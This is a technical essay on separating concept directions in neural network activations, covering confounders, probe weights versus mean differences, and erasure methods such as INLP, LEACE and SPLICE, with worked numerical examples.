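Projecting a broader category out of a concept's direction leaves a contrast between that concept and the category's other members. Suppose the direction for negative emotion is the average of the directions for anger, sadness and fear. If those three have equal lengths and equal cosines with each other, removing the average from each leaves three remainders that add up to zero, and the cosine between any two of them is −0.5. Steering with the remainder of anger therefore pushes away from sadness and fear. This measures the effect of making a text angry rather than sad or afraid, whereas steering with the original direction measures the effect of making it angry rather than neutral. A researcher might want either, but if a model refuses all hostile or unhappy messages,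 the contrast will have little effect on refusals and anger will seem irrelevant.

Projecting out a near-synonym removes almost all of a concept's effect. Suppose the directions for politeness and courtesy have a cosine of 0.95, and steering one unit along either raises compliance by 0.5. Projecting courtesy out of politeness leaves a vector of length 0.31, with an effect of 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 5% of the original. Projecting politeness out of courtesy gives the same result, so someone who tests each concept with the other removed could conclude that neither affects compliance. The remaining vector may also mostly reflect estimation error or a difference between the two sets of example texts.

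### Correlates that make no difference

An irrelevant correlate overlaps with the target but doesn't influence the outcome. Projecting it out leaves the target's effect unchanged. However, rescaling the remainder to length 1 makes that effect look larger, by a quarter if the cosine between the two directions is 0.6.

A possible example comes from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), which fitted directions for several kinds of behaviour. The direction for risk calibration, roughly how bold or cautious the model is, predicted its label well on new examples (R² of 0.795), but steering with it either left the behaviour unchanged or suppressed it. A direction for eagerness to use tools, from the same layer and with almost the same R² (0.792), did steer. The paper concludes that the risk direction co-occurs with bold or cautious behaviour but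 does not help produce it. This may be right, but one failed steering experiment doesn't establish that a concept is irrelevant. The vector did sometimes suppress behaviour, and it could work differently at another layer.

### When the removal is incomplete

Choosing the right concept is not enough if the researcher measures it badly. In the confounder case above, politeness has no effect on compliance. Suppose the friendliness scores have a reliability of 0.7. Their correlation with true friendliness, and so with compliance, is √0.7 = 0.837. Their correlation with politeness is 0.6 × 0.837 = 0.502. The coefficient of politeness is then

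(0.6 − 0.502 × 0.837) / (1 − 0.502²) = 0.18 / 0.748 ≈ 0.24

It should be zero. With a reliability of 0.9 it would still be 0.09.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how easily this misleads people. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. Over 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a significant but false association 92% of the time.

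A larger sample makes this worse because it gives more power to detect the leftover association. For 30,000 observations with weak correlations (0.2) among the variables and a respectable reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 25%, five times the nominal rate.

The same arithmetic applies to a direction. Suppose a researcher's estimate of the friendliness direction has a cosine of 0.837 with the true one, so it is off by about 33 degrees, and the error is at right angles to politeness. Projecting this estimate out of t leaves a vector that still raises compliance by 0.6 − 0.502 × 0.837 = 0.18. That is 30% of the original effect, all of it due to friendliness. The researcher could easily misreport this remainder as the part due to politeness alone.

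Editing the text can fail in the same way. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) warns that deleting a person's race from a question may not remove it, because a language model can still infer it from the person's name. Replacing the stated race with another is safer, since the model can use the stated race instead of inferring one.

Each additional concept that researchers project out to avoid incomplete removal could be a mediator or part of the target. A small remaining effect can therefore mean that they removed too little or too much.

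### Removing source and language from document embeddings

The case for removing a concept is much clearer when the task itself defines the nuisance. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) worked with document embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts so that software can find similar ones. If a political scientist pools senators' tweets with bill summaries and groups them by similarity, some groups will be mostly tweets or mostly bill summaries, whatever the topic. Fan and colleagues used LEACE to remove the source, or in other tests the language. LEACE stops linear classifiers from predicting a label while changing the embeddings as little as possible.

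One test used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each summary, the software searched a pooled collection for the summary of the same decision in another language. Between German and Italian, the embedding model E5-large ranked the right summary first 17.5% of the time before language was removed and 82.6% afterwards. All ten models improved on this language pair, though the weakest only rose from 0.3% to 2.3%. Another test grouped policy documents by similarity and compared the groups with human-assigned topic labels. For bills and newspaper articles, the purity of the groups (how far each one contained a single topic) rose in all ten models, in one of them from 0.380 to 0.549.

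Language is a clear choice for removal because the paired summaries describe the same decision in different languages, so language cannot be part of what makes them match. The choice is less clear for source. Newspapers and bills do not cover all topics equally, so removing the source may also remove some information about the topic, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the projection can distort content that depends on the removed concept. But when they checked the groups against topic labels, the groups matched the topics better after the removal, so it did more good than harm.

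They also checked for damage on unrelated tasks, using two models and two erasers, one fitted on bills and newspapers and the other on legal summaries. No score fell by more than 0.009 on eight legal and news retrieval tasks, and scores on eight tests of sentence similarity barely moved. In contrast, a cruder method that deletes the direction of greatest variation sometimes worked as well on the original task but drastically lowered scores for legal retrieval. These results suggest that the erasers preserve general quality, but they are weaker evidence about subtle losses within the original collections, where source and topic are correlated.

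The removal did not always help. It made no improvement for English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles each. Fan and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2024), who had mixed results when they removed language in multilingual search.

Erasure did much worse when the aim was to measure a concept's influence. In another of Toker and colleagues' datasets, a disease causes the symptoms that people describe in forum posts, and the task is to estimate how much each symptom affects a model's diagnosis. They compared the estimates with the effects of changing the symptom in the text. LEACE had an average error of 0.65, against 0.36 for the best method, which compares similar posts with different symptoms. A likely reason is that the symptoms correlate because they share a cause, so erasing one also removes information about the others and the disease.

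### Evidence about a concept's role

A researcher can learn more about a concept's role by changing one concept and checking whether the other changes too, for example by writing pairs of texts that differ only in the target concept. If making requests more polite raises their friendliness score, friendliness may be a mediator. If making them friendlier raises their politeness score, friendliness may be a confounder. If neither edit affects the other score, the overlap probably came from the choice of example texts, and removing it is easier to justify. This test requires directions that don't already mix the two concepts. Otherwise, a change in politeness will change the friendliness score even if friendliness stays the same.

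The effect under study determines what the edits should hold fixed. For a total effect, confounders should stay the same and mediators should be free to change. Toker and colleagues tried four ways of prompting a language model to write such pairs, and the instructions that distinguished confounders from mediators worked best. To make their own reference pairs, they changed one concept, updated everything downstream of it, and regenerated the text with the same writer's persona and template.

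But every edit also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence while keeping its meaning changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first result is little evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. They also re-examined an earlier study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant when compared with paraphrases. The comparison still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. A test for mediation needs the same baseline, so the friendliness score should rise more after a polite rewrite than after a neutral one.

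Steering allows a more direct test. The researcher adds the remainder t − 0.6m at an early layer, which raises politeness but leaves the friendliness score at that layer unchanged. They then read friendliness at later layers. If it rises more than it does after adding random vectors of the same length, the network is computing friendliness from politeness. Swapping the two concepts tests whether the network computes politeness from friendliness. Both can be true, as one might expect given how often Ong and colleagues found that two behaviours affected each other in opposite ways.

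Even a clear result needs some caution, because a later rise in friendliness could be a side effect of the intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) found that interventions meant to be minimal, including steering vectors, also changed how models continued unrelated passages from Wikipedia. Joshi and colleagues also point out that a vector that reliably changes behaviour can control the model but may not correspond to a variable the model uses without steering.

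### Reporting several removal sets

Often the evidence will leave more than one role possible. It is then better to report the effect under several defensible removal sets than to pick one. For the politeness example, suppose that the polite example texts also happened to be longer than the others. The sets might be these:

| Projected out of politeness | Question about compliance |
| --- | --- |
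| Nothing | What does everything that came with politeness in the examples do? |
| Length | What does politeness do, apart from the length of the examples? |
| Length and friendliness | What does politeness do other than through friendliness, if friendliness is a mediator? |
| Length, friendliness and gratitude | What do the other courtesies do by themselves? |

The researcher should choose the sets of concepts to remove before seeing the results, give a reason for each concept, and leave out any likely common effects. If the effect of politeness is similar for every set, it hardly matters whether friendliness is a confounder or a mediator. If the effect disappears when friendliness is removed, the finding depends on which it is, and the researcher should tell readers so.

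It also helps to remove concepts both one at a time and together. Kocielnik and colleagues steered models with a direction based on descriptions of risk-loving people, which changed how the models answered questionnaires about themselves. Other groups of directions also changed those answers. Removing these groups one at a time left 72% of the first direction's effect on average, while removing them all together left 7%, which was not distinguishable from zero. The individual removals alone would have made the direction seem largely independent of the others.

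## Finding directions that are not already mixtures

A badly estimated direction can leave part of the unwanted concept behind, as in the friendliness example. It can also damage the concept being studied. Suppose a researcher wants to remove text length from a politeness direction, and the network's true directions for the two, t and l, are at right angles. Projecting out l would then change nothing. But the long example texts happened to be more polite than the short ones, so the estimated length direction is 0.8l + 0.6t. Projecting this estimate out of t leaves

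t − 0.6(0.8l + 0.6t) = 0.64t − 0.48l

The projection has removed 36% of the politeness and added a push toward shorter texts. The remainder is orthogonal to the estimated length direction, but its cosine with the true length direction is −0.6.

Small errors in the estimate mostly mix l into t and remove little of t itself. If the estimate is off by 10 degrees in the same way, the projection removes 3% of t and adds −0.17l.

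### Probe weights and mean differences

Probes and mean differences go wrong in different ways. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained the problem with probes in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using an example from brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and a second picks up only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. The best classifier cancels the heartbeat by computing x₁ − x₂, so its weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first, although it picks up none of the signal.

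Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance within each class, which describes how the activations vary among examples with the same label. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier, has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Haufe and colleagues call w a filter, because it extracts the signal, and they call the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single filter, multiplying by the overall covariance Σₓ of the data recovers the pattern up to scale:

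a ∝ Σₓ w

For Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is the mean difference.

In their two-dimensional example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first coordinate's mean differs between the classes. Within each class, the coordinates have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The discriminant's weights are proportional to (1, 2), giving the uninformative coordinate twice the weight of the informative one. These weights are right for classification because their score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. They are a poor choice for removal, since projecting (1, 2) out of the activations only reduces the distance between the class means from 3 to 2.7.

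Noise of this kind doesn't affect a mean difference, but whatever co-occurs with the concept does. In the earlier beard example, the mean difference was p + 0.7m, where p is the network's vector for a beard and m its vector for a man. Suppose that half the faces have beards, p and m are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activations also contain independent noise with variance 0.02 in every direction. Fisher's discriminant is then proportional to p + 0.11m. It gives m little weight because the data include beardless men, which makes m an unreliable sign of a beard.

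So neither mean differences nor probes give cleaner directions in general. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two methods on image classifiers, using pairs of images with and without a concept to find its true direction. The concepts included timestamps added to skin photographs and extra brightness in X-rays of hands. Mean differences were closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of one network on all three datasets, but probes were better at separating examples with the concept from those without it.

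In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the directions in between as well. They used the formula

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the discriminant, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, the direction moves from (1, 2) at λ = 0 to (1, 1) at λ = 0.15 and (10, 1) at λ = 2.85.

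They tested 13 values of λ, plus the mean difference itself, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect on everything, so they compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Probing worked best with λ near the average within-class variance per dimension, where an example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ at 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction closer to the mean difference. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

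For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction did 27 to 56% better. But the sentiment probes came from different texts than the steering prompts. When the texts matched, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, while the gap between the best probe and the best steering direction remained.

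Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, suggest a reason for the gap. Across four language models and 50 concepts, they measured how strongly a small movement along each direction changes the model's output in general. The change was 26.4% larger for mean differences than for probes. Restricting probes to the directions that change the output most improved their steering by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced their accuracy at detecting concepts by only 3%.

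This evidence favours using mean differences in steering experiments, both for the target concept and for the concepts to remove. The choice of example texts then matters more, because a mean difference does not separate a concept from others that co-occur with it in those texts.

### Why a probe can mix concepts that the network separates

It would be natural to expect a probe to ignore other concepts whenever the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can fail. They considered a concept that someone wants to remove, such as gender, and a main task that should survive, such as predicting a person's profession. They made three assumptions:

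- The concept and the task occupy separate coordinates of the activation.
- The concept's own coordinates are enough to classify every example correctly.
- Among the examples nearest the boundary of a probe that uses only those coordinates, the task coordinates also predict the concept.

The lemma covers maximum-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Under its assumptions, such a probe always gives some weight to the task coordinates. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends toward the same solution when the classes are separable.

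The proof starts with the probe that uses only the concept and tilts it slightly toward the task. The nearest examples move farther from the boundary, because the task coordinates also predict their labels. Other examples may move closer, but they started farther away, so a small enough tilt still increases the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The original probe therefore did not have the maximum margin.

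Four invented people show how large the tilt can be. Each person is a point (gender, profession), with (1, 1) and (3, −1) belonging to one gender and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) to the other. The weights (1, 0) classify gender perfectly, and the nearest people are 1 from the boundary. With equal weights on gender and profession, all four people are 1.41 from the boundary. No other weights put the nearest people farther away, so the probe for gender weights profession as heavily as gender.

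Each combination of gender and profession occurs once here, so the labels are uncorrelated. The mean difference for gender is (4, 0), which has no profession component. If 80% of each gender were at the points near the boundary, the mean difference would be (2.8, 1.2), because it depends on how many examples of each kind there are. The maximum-margin probe would stay the same, since it depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

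Kumar and colleagues used gender and profession to show the consequence. Suppose a fair classifier predicts profession from the sign of the profession coordinate and ignores gender. Someone then projects out the gender probe to keep the classifier fair. With the probe weights from the four people, the projection moves a person at (g, p) to ((g − p)/2, (p − g)/2), so the profession coordinate now depends on gender. The table shows the effect on three people with the same profession.

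| Before projection (gender, profession) | Profession coordinate afterwards | Predicted profession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (−3, 1) | 2 | Correct |
| (1, 1) | 0 | Undecided |
| (2, 1) | −0.5 | Wrong |

The classifier has not changed, but it now gives people of the same profession different results depending on their gender. Later projections cannot undo this, because the first one deleted the information needed to separate the two coordinates again. Kumar and colleagues also proved that repeating the procedure keeps shrinking the activations and can eventually destroy everything in them, which takes only two projections in this two-dimensional example.

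### What the experiments found

The theorem covers an idealized case, so Kumar and colleagues also tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its weights. They began with classifiers that could not have learned the unwanted concept, because every training example had the same value of it. A correct removal should leave such a classifier unchanged. They then varied how often the concept and task labels agreed in the data used for the removal, where 50% means no correlation.

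| Task | Concept removed | Task accuracy after INLP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance, if the labels agreed more than 50% of the time |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, if the labels agreed more than 50% of the time |
| Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60%, if the labels agreed more than 50% of the time |
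| Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Chance at every level |

On the number-word task, accuracy fell faster when the labels agreed more often. Stopping the removal when accuracy first fell did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement, changing a sentence's length at that point shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the removal began. A fall in task accuracy after a removal therefore does not prove that the network was using the concept, which undermines the amnesic probing method.

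These results are from 2022 and cover only small language models and one removal method. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with exclamation marks as the unwanted concept. They found that INLP and two newer methods, RLACE and LEACE, caused similar damage, which grew with the correlation. LEACE does not train a probe. It uses the covariance between activations and labels, which for a yes-or-no concept amounts to using the mean difference. So replacing the probe does not prevent the damage if the data remain correlated.

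More recent measurements suggest that moderate correlation does less harm to probes. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,459 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training data. In two language models, the probes' scores tracked the true labels about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and then got worse. This is compatible with the proof by Kumar and colleagues, which shows only that the unwanted weight is not zero. But even if a probe measures a concept accurately, removing that concept may still affect others. Mueller and colleagues found that steering with features that seemed specific to one concept often changed several others.

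### Choosing better examples

The simplest remedy is to balance the data so that the other concept is equally common in examples with and without the target concept. For beards, the bearded and beardless groups would contain the same proportion of men. Having equal numbers of examples in the two groups is not enough on its own. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes trained on such data often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

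Sometimes one of the combinations does not exist. If every bearded face belongs to a man, a researcher can still compare bearded men with beardless men. The vector m then cancels and the mean difference is p. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise recommends training the probe for an unwanted feature in an image classifier on images from a single class. This approach assumes that the network represents a beard on a man the same way it would represent any other beard.

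Balancing only works for concepts that someone has thought of and labelled. Counterfactual pairs, in which two texts differ only in the target concept, can balance everything else too, and Kumar and colleagues suggest them as an alternative to probe-based removal. Pairs help because they give both groups the same topics, lengths and writers. Subtracting within each pair adds no further benefit, since the average of the paired differences always equals the difference between the two averages. If making a text more polite also makes it longer, every pair contains the same error, and collecting more pairs will not remove it.

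Pairs also allow methods that analyze how the differences vary. Mueller and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent activations as combinations of a few features. The version trained on differences between paired inputs stayed steady up to a correlation of 1.0 between the two concepts, whereas the probes began to degrade at 0.5. But it recovered the concepts less accurately than the probes at correlations up to 0.9.

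When no pairs exist, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, match each activation from the texts with the concept to the most similar activation from the texts without it. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. For a direction based on unsafe and safe answers, this revealed components related to refusing requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. However, the matched activations can still differ in several concepts, so they are not true counterfactuals.

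### Fitting several concepts together

Holstege and colleagues instead estimate the main task and the unwanted concept together, by training two logistic regressions whose weights must be at right angles. Their method repeats this to find further directions, and accepts a direction as part of the unwanted concept only if it predicts that concept better than it predicts the main task. In artificial data with known directions, it preserved task information that the other methods partly removed. It also outperformed them on photographs of birds and faces when the correlation was strong. On text, it passed the test with classifiers that had never learned the unwanted concept, but only matched LEACE and RLACE in the ordinary removal test.

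Erogullari and colleagues fit all their concept directions together and penalize every pair that is not at right angles, rather than strictly requiring orthogonality. The directions became almost orthogonal while still separating the examples nearly as well as before. However, too strong a penalty is likely to produce arbitrary orthogonal directions that no longer represent the concepts.

Both methods assume that the directions should not overlap. If the network actually aligns "December" with "Christmas", a joint fit will force the two directions apart, just as projection would. Good classification with the fitted directions is weak evidence that this hasn't happened, since activations have so many dimensions that very different directions can separate the same examples.

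### Extracting a direction across environments

A different kind of joint fit uses one concept in several environments, such as different prompt styles. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) presents CARE, a method that splits a concept's direction into a shared part and a separate part for each environment, at right angles to the shared one. CARE fits all the parts together. The shared part has to help predict the concept in every environment, while each separate part can capture what is specific to its environment.

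They tested this by making the environment a misleading clue. In one task, the concept was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and the environment was whether the sentence was simple or contained a relative clause. In another, the concept was whether a request is harmful, and the environment was whether it was direct or disguised, for example as role-play. The environment matched the label in 95% of training examples. The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of directions from the language model Gemma-2B when this percentage changed.

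| Task and direction | 95% agreement | 50% agreement | 5% agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular or plural: mean difference | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Singular or plural: logistic probe | 92.5 | 51.2 | 9.2 |
| Singular or plural: CARE, shared part | 94.3 | 82.0 | 68.5 |
| Harmful request: mean difference | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
| Harmful request: logistic probe | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 |
| Harmful request: CARE, shared part | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |

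A direction that detected only the environment would score 95, 50 and 5%. The mean-difference direction for singular and plural scored very close to that, so it had hardly captured grammatical number. Testing it on data like the training data would not have shown this.

Across 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test, one of CARE's two versions was significantly the most accurate in 28. But CARE did not always recover the direction. For harmful requests at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, its shared part was only 44.5% accurate when the agreement was reversed. Karlekar and colleagues also tried fitting an ordinary probe first and then adding corrections at right angles to it, but this was no substitute for CARE. For singular and plural in Gemma-2B, it was 7.3% accurate in the reversed test, probably because the first direction was already a mixture.

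The steering results were closer. A version of CARE changed the model's preferred continuations most in 19 of the 30 cases, and the plain mean difference did in the other 11. In GPT-2, a mean difference that was only 6% accurate in the reversed test still steered better than CARE. Successful steering is therefore not evidence that a direction is free of other concepts.

Swapping the environments' separate parts can also show whether one direction is enough for a concept. Karlekar and colleagues tried this on artificial cases with known answers. The swap made almost no difference to accuracy when only the shared part carried the concept, but accuracy fell sharply when the environments represented the concept differently. In such cases, discarding the separate parts as contamination would remove some of the concept.

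### Whether the overlap comes from the data or the network

The most direct test is to estimate both directions again from data in which the concepts are uncorrelated. For beards and neckties, a researcher could use only pictures of men, with equal numbers for all four combinations of beard and tie. If the cosine between the new directions is about zero, the original overlap came from the choice of pictures, and the new directions can replace the old ones with no need for projection. Nicolson and colleagues found this with "red" and "triangle", whose directions overlapped only when the two were correlated in the example pictures.

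If the cosine stays high, the overlap may come from the network, as with the aligned months in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, or from a third concept that nobody balanced, such as formality. Changing the correlation in several steps is more informative than a single comparison, because an overlap that comes from the data should rise and fall with the correlation.

Noise can make this test misleading. A balanced sample is usually smaller, so its directions contain more error, and independent errors shrink cosines. If the error in each direction is as long as the direction itself, a true cosine of 0.6 will appear as about 0.3. A fair comparison uses an equally small sample of the original, correlated data.

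A shared set of comparison texts can make the directions for unrelated concepts overlap. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average of the same neutral texts from the averages for polite texts and for technical texts. If the three averages are equally far from each other, the two directions have a cosine of 0.5, even if politeness and technical content are unrelated. Using a separate set of neutral texts for each direction does not help if both sets have the same average. It is better to compare polite with impolite texts and technical with non-technical ones, keeping the other concept balanced in each comparison.

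Another way to check a probe is to measure its accuracy only on examples that break the usual association, such as men without beards. Kumar and colleagues compare this accuracy with that of a second probe, which could not have learned the association because it was trained on a single class. A large gap means the original probe relies on the other concept.

If an overlap persists through these tests, it is a property of the network, so better examples will not remove it. Whether to project it out then depends on its causal role.

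## Choosing the projection and seeing what it deletes

A researcher can remove a chosen direction by subtracting each activation's component along it. Other projections remove the same direction but also adjust the rest of the activation, either to change the activation less on average or to protect another concept.

A projection is a linear map that has no further effect the second time. Its kernel contains the directions it sends to zero, and its range is the subspace in which its outputs lie. In two dimensions, every projection with the kernel (1, 0) has the form

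(x, y) → (cy, y)

for some number c. If c is 0, the range is at right angles to the kernel and the projection is orthogonal. Any other c gives an oblique projection, which fills the first coordinate with a multiple of the second. Whatever the value of c, the output no longer depends on x.

### Right angles and correlated scores

Suppose the two coordinates, x and y, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 across the data. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but the scores along them are x and y, which correlate 0.5. So projecting out (1, 0) leaves y, and y still predicts x. In general, the scores along two vectors a and b have covariance aᵀΣb, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Right angles guarantee uncorrelated scores only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

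If the concept is x itself, (1, 0) is therefore the wrong direction to delete. The concept's covariances with the two coordinates are 1 and 0.5, so the direction to project out is (1, 0.5). This leaves a multiple of y − 0.5x, the residual from regressing y on x. Its covariance with x is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so the two are uncorrelated.

### Linear guardedness

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this works in general. Activations linearly guard a concept if, for any convex loss function (including the usual ones for training classifiers), no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. They showed that this holds exactly when every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the concept's label. For a concept with separate classes, this means every class has the same mean activation.

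One half of the proof uses the fact that the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, that prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor cannot beat a constant guess. The other half starts from the best constant guess. If the class means differ, adding some small weight on the activations along the difference lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

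Let s be the vector of covariances between the activations and the label. A projection P turns s into Ps, so P produces linear guardedness exactly when Ps = 0, that is, when s is in the kernel of P. For a yes-or-no concept, s is a multiple of the mean difference. A probe's weights can point in a different direction, so projecting them out can fail, as it did in the example from Haufe and colleagues. The theorem sets no condition on the range of P.

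He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, even for linear methods, the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, so a linear probe's chance-level performance on those data is no evidence about new data. They add that members of one class can still tend to score higher than members of another when the class means are equal. For example, if one class has scores of 1, 1 and −2 and the other always scores 0, both average 0, but a random member of the first class outscores the second two times out of three.

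### Deriving LEACE

LEACE is the eraser that achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. Its three steps are easy to follow in an example from Belrose and colleagues. The four activations (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2) are equally common, and their concept labels are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Each activation's second coordinate is its first coordinate plus its label.

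1. Whiten the activations, so that they have variance 1 in every direction and perpendicular scores are uncorrelated. Here, replacing (x, y) with (x, y − x) does this.
2. Project out the concept's covariance orthogonally. The label equals y − x, so its covariance lies along the second whitened coordinate, and the projection leaves (x, 0).
3. Unwhiten the result by undoing the first step. Adding x back to the second coordinate gives (x, x).

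Orthogonally projecting out the mean difference would give (x, 0) instead. Both results guard the concept, but the orthogonal projection has a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. The second coordinate contained a copy of x unrelated to the concept, and LEACE keeps it.

Whitening minimizes the change to each activation because it splits the activation into uncorrelated components, only one of which covaries with the label. Any linear eraser has to remove that component. The others are uncorrelated with it, so changing them can't make up for any of the loss, and it is best to leave them as they are.

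For a yes-or-no concept, the three steps combine into one formula. With μ as the average activation and w = Σ⁻¹s,

h → h − s (w · (h − μ)) / (w · s)

The vector w gives the weights of a least-squares probe, so LEACE measures the concept with that probe and subtracts it along the mean difference. Mean projection uses the mean difference for both steps, and projecting out a probe uses the probe's weights for both.

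Oblique projections can make activations longer, as when LEACE sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) in the example. When Belrose and colleagues first tried erasing a concept at every layer, activations in some models grew until the computation broke down. They solved this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection that has the same kernel, and any such mixture still sends s to zero.

The table compares the main projections, including SPLICE, which the next part explains.

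| Projection | Kernel | Range | Linear guardedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal removal of one direction | That direction | At right angles to the kernel | Only if the direction is s |
| Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) | The weights of every probe trained so far | At right angles to the kernel | Approximate, once new probes fail |
| Mean projection | The mean difference | At right angles to the kernel | Yes |
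| Spectral removal (SAL) | The main directions of covariance with the labels | At right angles to the kernel | Yes, if it removes all of them |
| LEACE | All directions of covariance with the labels | Chosen to change activations least | Yes |
| SPLICE | The same as LEACE | Includes the covariance with a second label | Yes |

Mean projection and spectral removal are identical for a yes-or-no concept. INLP usually removes by far the most dimensions. In one test on BERT, an early language model, INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing part-of-speech information, while LEACE erased it by removing 17.

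### Protecting a second label

LEACE uses only the labels of the concept it removes, which is why it can damage correlated concepts. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. Let t be the covariance between the activations and a second label that should survive. Their method, SPLICE, finds the projection with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies

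Ps = 0 and Pt = t

The first condition puts s in the kernel and the second puts t in the range. The derivation again starts by whitening the activations. In the whitened space, SPLICE deletes the image of s, keeps the image of t and leaves everything orthogonal to both unchanged, then reverses the whitening. The result equals LEACE only if s and t are orthogonal after whitening, which is different from being orthogonal before it.

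Suppose s points along (1, 0) and t is (0.6, 0.8). Orthogonal projection turns t into (0, 0.8). A projection that sends (x, y) to (cy, y) keeps t intact only if 0.8c = 0.6, so c must be 0.75. But this projection also turns (0, 1), whose first coordinate was zero, into (0.75, 1). LEACE sets c to the slope from regressing x on y, so it replaces the deleted coordinate with the best linear prediction from the remaining one. The slope is 0.5 if the coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5.

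| Projection | (x, y) becomes | (0.6, 0.8) becomes | Mean squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orthogonal | (0, y) | (0, 0.8) | 1 |
| LEACE | (0.5y, y) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.75 |
| SPLICE | (0.75y, y) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.81 |

The more closely s and t align, the larger c has to be for SPLICE to keep t. If t were (0.98, 0.2), c would be 4.9. If s and t were parallel, no projection could delete one and keep the other.

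### What a refitted classifier can recover

The outputs (0, y), (0.5y, y) and (0.75y, y) all contain y and nothing else, so a new classifier can do equally well with any of them. For example, weights (a, b) on SPLICE's output give 0.75ay + by, the same as a weight of 0.75a + b on y after the orthogonal projection.

This is a case of the second theorem by Holstege and colleagues. If two projections have the same kernel, an invertible linear map converts the outputs of one into the outputs of the other. Linear classifiers refitted to the two sets of outputs will make identical predictions, as long as training does not penalize large weights and the best fit is unique. The information lost therefore depends only on the kernel. SPLICE moves the remaining information to where an existing readout may be able to use it, but it does not recover anything that mean projection deletes.

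Invertibility also explains why shrinking a direction does not erase it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes this point about soft filters, which scale down some directions without setting them to zero. If a filter divides a coordinate by 10, a refitted classifier can multiply its weight on that coordinate by 10.

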